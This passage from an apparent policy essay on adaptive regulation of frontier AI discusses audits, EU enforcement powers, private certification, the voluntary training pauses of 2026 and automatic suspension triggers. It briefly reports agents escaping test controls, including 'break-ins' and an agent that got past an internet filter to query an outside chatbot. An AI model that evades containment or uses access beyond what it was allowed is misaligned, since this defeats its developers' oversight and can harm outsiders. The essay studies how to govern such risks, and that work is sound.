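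Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which do not have to wait for an incident. An auditor who can read test logs may find something the developer has overlooked. An audit that only compares a company's written policies with the law would have missed the three break-ins in Anthropic's test records. The value of an audit also depends on who reads the result, because officials learn nothing from an auditor who reports only to the developer.

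The European Commission has had the strongest powers of the three governments since August 2, 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. These powers let it learn about a model and act on what it learns, as adaptive regulation requires. But they concern models on the European market, so it is less certain how far they apply to a model that a developer uses only in internal tests.

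### Regulating companies and letting regulators compete

Many rules apply to a model if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives several reasons to regulate companies instead. Developers update their models almost weekly, so officials may struggle to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Thresholds also become outdated. Some did not cover models trained to reason at length, even though those models were plainly among the most capable.

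Ball and Ramakrishnan develop the idea of regulating companies rather than individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A rule for companies can cover internal models, security and research practices as well as public releases. An official could then ask how OpenAI isolated its test environments, whichever model it was testing. Officials would learn more about a company's general conduct but may learn less about whether a particular model is dangerous, so the model would still need to be tested.

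Ball also doubts that one central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, under government supervision.

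Under this proposal, the private body learns about the company and can refuse to certify it. Different bodies might also try different safeguards, which would produce evidence about which ones work. They could also pass information between developers, who may hesitate to share it directly because of antitrust law. But the government would learn mainly what the private bodies passed on.

Developers that could not pay for a catastrophe have the least incentive to join. In the safeguard example with a 3% chance of $10bn of harm, protection from lawsuits is worth up to $300m to a developer that could pay in full, but only $30m to one worth $1bn. The poorer developer would therefore stay outside the system rather than install a $50m safeguard in exchange for protection.

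Competition may also favor the least demanding certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but officials would need enough expertise to recognize poor certification before it led to harm. The protection would not cover every accident. If agents broke into an outsider's computers during a developer's own tests, the developer would remain liable because no customer had misused the model.

### The voluntary pauses of 2026

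OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after finding that agents had escaped their controls. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

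OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in a training run got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

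These decisions are evidence that developers will sometimes give up time and money in response to a warning. The companies also acted faster than a legislature could have. But each company decided for itself what counted as a warning, what to stop and when to start again, and no official could veto a decision to resume. The public learned that the developers were worried, but most of the evidence stayed inside the companies.

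"Confident" is also hard for outsiders to check. A stronger commitment would name the tests a new safeguard had to pass and let an outside evaluator run them. It would also have to withstand commercial pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company can revise a voluntary trigger when keeping it becomes expensive, which is often when the trigger matters most.

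A pause can also interrupt learning. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations as well as training because the evaluations were a source of danger. That may have been sensible, but stopping evaluations does not show whether a new safeguard works. Someone has to test the safeguard in a better-isolated environment before there is a reason to resume.

### Delay, capture and releases that nobody can reverse

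Van der Merwe and colleagues doubted that agencies could revise rules quickly enough for AI, and delay can be expensive. If the benefit and harm in the release example both arrive evenly over a year, each month that a harmful model remains in full use costs society a net $333m. At that rate, a delay of 84 days, the time between the Medicare breach and OpenAI telling Australia about it, would cost about $0.9bn.

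A rule should suspend a release automatically after a serious incident, without waiting for an agency to act, and leave the agency to decide whether to lift the suspension. When the chance of harm is only 25%, suspending the model for a month loses an average of $125m from harmless models and saves an average of $83m from harmful ones. After an incident that raises the chance to 50%, suspension loses $83m and saves $167m.

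A fixed trigger also makes it harder for a developer to win favors from its regulator, because outsiders can more easily check whether an agency suspended a model after a listed event than judge a private discussion of the evidence. But the developer may influence the trigger before it takes effect, and controls much of the monitoring afterward. An agency that relies on the developer's count of incidents needs the right to inspect the logs. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that industries can capture specialized regulators, and suggest that lawsuits by victims may require less expertise from the government.

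The most serious objection to adaptive regulation is that some releases are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. But it can still control the order of release. The developer can first offer the model on its own servers, then give the weights to a few organizations that agree to protect them, and publish the weights only after both stages have produced reassuring evidence. Each step makes withdrawal harder, so each should require stronger evidence than the one before.

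Even a model on the developer's servers may become hard to withdraw once businesses depend on it. An agency could require the developer to switch the model off briefly during the trial and restore an older one. The agency would then learn how hard withdrawal is before the release expands, and the developer would have less opportunity to make it harder without the agency noticing. The exercise would not take back information that users had already obtained from the model, or recover a stolen copy.
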